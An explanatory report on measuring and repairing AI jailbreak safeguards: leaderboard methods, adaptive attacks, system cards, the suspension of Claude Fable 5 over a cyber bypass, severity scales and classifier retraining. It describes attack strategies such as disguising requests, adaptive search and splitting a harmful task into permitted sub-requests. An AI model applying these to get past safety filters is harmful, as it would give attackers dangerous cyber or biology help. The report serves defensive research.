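Errors in judging the answers can also hide jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used an automated judge that missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69% on average and fall below the 75% bar. In biology, the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models. It can't be the only reason, because the expert's ten biological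 jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 passed the bar. The judge probably misses fewer of the complete, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces.

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the results for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, and found no successful jailbreaks. The test settings did not favour the two strongest models either. Timm and colleagues ran the first stage on them with less reasoning than on the others, and less reasoning generally makes a model easier to jailbreak.

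They did not check whether the answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising attacks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 suggesting that this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, developers can rely less on disguise to make the answers inaccurate.

### Why the limit does not cover an adaptive attacker

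The 0.3% limit applies only to someone who picks combinations the way Timm and colleagues did. On Grok 4.5, the expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate, even though the expert chose combinations without feedback from the model.

An adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt. Suppose a jailbreak works only if the attacker gets ten independent choices right, each with two options. One combination in 1,024 works, and 1,000 random samples would miss it 38% of the time. If the attacker can tell after each attempt whether it came closer to working, they can find the jailbreak in at most 11 attempts by changing one choice at a time and keeping whatever helps. In this example, the share of combinations that work, about 0.1%, is almost useless for estimating how many attempts a guided search needs.

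The effort needed to break a safeguard depends on how much feedback the attacker gets. If every failed attempt produces the same refusal, the attacker learns nothing from it and has to search at random. Real systems usually give partial feedback. In the control experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li, attackers succeeded only when they could use their earlier attempts and the replies.

Timm and colleagues leave out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore a good way to identify weak safeguards, because a model that falls to fixed combinations of known techniques will probably fall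 to an adaptive attacker too. It is much less informative about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack had already got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, a month before the model was tested for the leaderboard.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly describes the results as a floor and warns that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified secure.

### What current system cards report

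A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to FAR.AI, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not how they compare with a competitor's.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Breaking Fable's safeguards would therefore give an attacker roughly what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

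OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's evaluations found the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly fixed the problem. The card also rates both models at OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the models that became easier to jailbreak could do serious harm.

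The decline followed a large improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI collected some of those jailbreaks by attacking GPT-5.6 Sol or earlier models, the comparison would favour GPT-6 Astra, because attacks adapted to one model often fail on another.

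The 59% also seems hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI was probably measuring the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the model and its filters together. OpenAI had strengthened the filters for GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers that read the model's activations. The two sets of attacks also differ, so the gap between the results is only indirect evidence that the filters provided much of the protection.

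A single refusal rate does not show how protection changes as the attack budget grows. OpenAI's card for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, comes closer to showing this. Both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. This is stronger evidence than a result at one budget, though OpenAI ran the test itself.

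SecureBio, an outside group, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before the model's release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one benchmark, SecureBio asked the model to help evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request. But when OpenAI turned off the biological classifiers, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

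SecureBio counted refusals and did not search for jailbreaks, so its 100% figure does not estimate how much effort an attack would take. The test is still useful because it found a weakness in the early version that testing the complete system would have missed, because the classifiers blocked every request both before and after the repair. Anyone who got past the classifiers in that version would have faced a model that refused almost nothing.

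## Repairing a filter after a new attack gets through

Even a developer with a strong filter should expect to learn of an attack that gets past it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that nobody can probably make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer who receives a report of a new attack should work through these steps:

1. Confirm the report. Rerun the attack several times on the deployed system, and check that the answers contain help the filter should have blocked.
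2. Judge its severity, which depends on what the attacker gains and on how many other tasks the technique works for.
3. Retrain the filter on examples of the attack, or lower its threshold until a retrained version is ready.
4. Measure the cost to harmless users, especially those whose requests resemble the attack.
5. Attack the repaired filter with variants of the technique, and repeat the earlier tests on other attack families.

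Checking a report first can make a repair unnecessary, because some reports describe behaviour that the developer allows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes 11 possible breaks that an outside testing firm reported. One was a request to find and patch a software flaw, which Anthropic's rules permit.

The last step matters because an attacker whose method stops working will probably modify it before inventing a new one. Adding examples of one attack family can also weaken detection of others, as it did with MTK.

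### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyberdefence partners access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch.

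Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

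Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. The fear seemed reasonable, because a complete bypass would have given everyone access to Mythos 5's abilities, and three days after the launch nobody could be sure how much the new technique could bypass. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

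Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

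To support its view, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that was new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which was tried on code with simple flaws and so could reveal only simple flaws. A more informative test would use the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but describes no such test. It also says researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Most of the technical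 detail about the case comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in getting the controls lifted.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor depends on how it set the filter. It set the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

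Suppose the most harmful requests score 0.8 on a filter, and a disguise lowers every score by 0.2. A disguised harmful request then scores 0.6, so it gets through if the threshold is 0.7 but is blocked if the threshold is 0.3. Even at 0.3, the disguise gets a borderline request through by lowering its score from 0.4 to 0.2, so a tester can report a bypass although the filter still blocks the most harmful requests. But the lower threshold only helps if the disguise doesn't lower scores too much. A disguise that lowers them by 0.6 gets the most harmful requests past either threshold.

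In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that its classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
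| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, patching, responding to an attack | Allow, though the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic also distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them.

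Amazon's report spans two of these groups. Finding flaws that other models can also find is in the low-risk category, which supports Anthropic's label of "minor". Writing exploits is on the high-risk list, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The case for calling the demonstration minor therefore depends on whether weaker models could easily do the same. The government and Anthropic were partly discussing different things, since the government was concerned that someone had got past the safeguards and Anthropic replied about how little that person had gained.

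### Scoring severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed the need for a common way to judge jailbreaks, since developers had no agreed standard for which to fix first and governments had none for when to intervene. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker models.
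- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted tester has kept confidential gets zero.

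The sum of the scores sets a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they may not lower it.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every vulnerability scanner detects it.

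This rule stops a developer from treating every harmless trick as an emergency, but it also makes the score depend on which tasks the reporter happened to try. A broad technique demonstrated only on an easy task could score zero, so the developer should try it on harder tasks before settling on a low score. The developer should also update the score as circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. For example, a leak immediately raises the discoverability of a confidential technique.

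Developers may not be neutral judges of their own failures. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies his group tests for listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own repair schedules and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale would make these disputes easier to settle only if someone other than the developer could also apply it.

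In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, made a later proposal that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the Forum's proposal to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws.

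### What blocking 99% of a known attack shows

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This shows that the repair worked on the attack it was built for, but it is evidence of known-family generalisation at most, and of even less generalisation if the test prompts closely resembled the training examples.

The 99% block rate doesn't cover reworded versions of Amazon's prompts, other ways of presenting an attack as defensive work, or attacks by someone who has studied the new classifier. A classifier that had learned only the wording of Amazon's prompts could reach the same rate.

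Even with the original technique, an attacker who keeps trying may get past a filter that misses 1% of attempts, unless account monitoring flags the blocked requests first. Anthropic adds that in the rare cases where an attack gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help the attacker.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which was hard to avoid because the reported technique looked like ordinary defensive work. The extra false alarms are weak evidence that the classifier responds to more than the exact wording of Amazon's prompts, so it probably blocks some variants too, though only a test on variants can show how many.

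### Retraining from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly instead of relying on a fixed filter to resist them all. They tested how well a filter could adapt when its developer had only a few examples of an attack, and they measured variants separately.

They used six published jailbreak techniques and created a variant of each, for example by adding a second trick or changing the disguise. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a classifier with 8 billion weights that checks prompts before they reach the model. The best of their five repair methods worked as follows:

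1. Take one successful example of each technique.
2. Have another language model describe the strategy behind the example and write up to 1,000 imitations that ask for other kinds of harm.
3. Fine-tune the filter on the examples, the imitations and harmless prompts from real users.
4. Set the threshold so that the filter refuses as often as it did before.

Averaged over three protected models, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for new prompts that used the original techniques and by 93.6% for the variants. If an attack had worked half the time before the repair, the original technique would then work 0.2% of the time and the variant 3.2% of the time, which is 16 times as often.

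Attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% with all of them, averaged over original techniques and variants together. Another repair method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also cut the success of the original techniques more than 15-fold after a single example of each. But it lost much more of its benefit on the variants than fine-tuning did, as one would expect of rules that match particular strings. A developer who tested only the original attacks could easily have concluded that the rules worked nearly as well.

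Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals of harmless prompts, whereas Anthropic's repair noticeably affected programmers. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues took their harmless prompts from real conversations from which automated tools had removed inappropriate content, so few would have resembled an attack. They also suspect the filter improved partly because it had now trained on prompts from the same collection. A developer who repeats their method should measure false alarms on the harmless requests closest to the attack, which in Anthropic's case were requests for help with code.

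The researchers also chose the variants in advance and did not search for new attacks on the repaired filters. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer repairs its filter might design attacks around that process. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the repair extends to modest changes in an attack, and doesn't measure how well the filter would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

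In 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tried a repair on MTK that worked on three models but backfired on the fourth. MTK does not fine-tune a classifier, so this does not contradict the 2024 result.

Anthropic went beyond imitating known attacks when it more recently trained Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers. It collected harmful exchanges and reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks that concerned it most, then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated red-teaming programs. This addresses part of the weakness in the 2024 experiment, because a program that searches for new attacks can find more than close copies of old ones.

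To repair a filter quickly, the developer also has to find out about new attacks. Anthropic has set up a programme for outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It initially required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. In October, Zhang and colleagues described the safety assessments that Claude writes after its own responses. These assessments have also helped the company improve its other classifiers.

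A developer can still respond only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response best suited to harm that requires many exchanges, which give the developer time to intervene. It is inadequate on its own where a single answer could do great damage. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, without waiting for a finished repair.

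### The cost to users after the repair

When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the system usually sends it to a weaker Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A user blocked by mistake therefore usually gets an answer from the weaker model instead of no answer. The table shows how often Anthropic said these interventions happened over the summer of 2026.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
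|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| 30 June | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |

Anthropic's launch figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, as The Hacker News points out, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests and blocks were independent, blocking 5% of sessions would correspond to blocking about one request in 1,000.

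An average over all users also hides the effect on specialists. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 diverted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic itself classifies responding to an attack as benign. One person's early experience doesn't establish how common the problem was, but it fits the company's admission that it set the filters broadly to release the model sooner.

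Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the block. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now go to a weaker model far less often. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so professional researchers gained much less.

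The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it in two ways. It says in one place that the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measurements, because interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives.

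Part of the reduction in interventions comes from a rule change. Anthropic now lets any Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still blocks them from developing exploits or searching compiled programs for flaws. The classifier may now allow requests it had to block under the old rules, which lowers the number of interventions even if it has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

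The classifier also seems to have improved. It blocked significantly less purely defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifier did, including tasks the old rules already treated as harmless, such as patching known flaws. It still blocked more of this work than the filter on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1.

For the June repair, Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, which it said amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Less than three months later, Anthropic's rules allowed most of this. The 99% block rate is therefore a poor guide to what Fable 5.1 will refuse, and anyone rerunning Amazon's prompts on it would first have to decide which answers still count as failures.

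### Whether the filters stayed robust

False alarms can fall because the filter's threshold was raised, which lets more attacks through, or because the filter was trained better, which doesn't necessarily let more through. To find out which happened, testers have to attack the old and new filters in the same way.

For the August biology update, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate or results from attempted jailbreaks. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in biology or any other domain, but it published that result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July, nine days before the update. Neither source shows whether the updated biology filter resists attacks as well as the old one did.

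The evidence for cybersecurity is better. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker eight times each against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker could call the model up to 400 times, learned which requests the filter had blocked, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task had a clearly harmful goal, such as deploying ransomware in a test environment, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved it. Anthropic found the two models comparably robust.

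This test addresses the right question, since it is adaptive and compares both systems under the same conditions. The newly permitted search for flaws in source code should not distort the comparison much, because an attack counted as successful only if it produced a harmful result. But Anthropic built the attacker, and an attacker that fails against both models could not reveal a moderate decline in either.

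Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this would imply that finding one takes at least 25 hours on average. The 1,000-hour bounty before Fable 5's launch would imply at least 330 hours for that model. The lower figure reflects a shorter test and is not evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker, but a test that short could miss a substantial decline in robustness. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

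Anthropic sums up the results by saying it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This claim is weaker than it may appear, because the company describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop would be hard to find, so it might not qualify, even though a well-funded attacker could use it.

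Retraining may not be able to repair the weakness behind the remaining ten breaks that Trajectory Labs reported. The testers split each task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability, without revealing the overall goal. The filter blocked them when they did state the goal. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that it helped only a little, but Anthropic does not report testing this. A classifier trained to block the individual requests would also block the defensive work that the September update was meant to allow.
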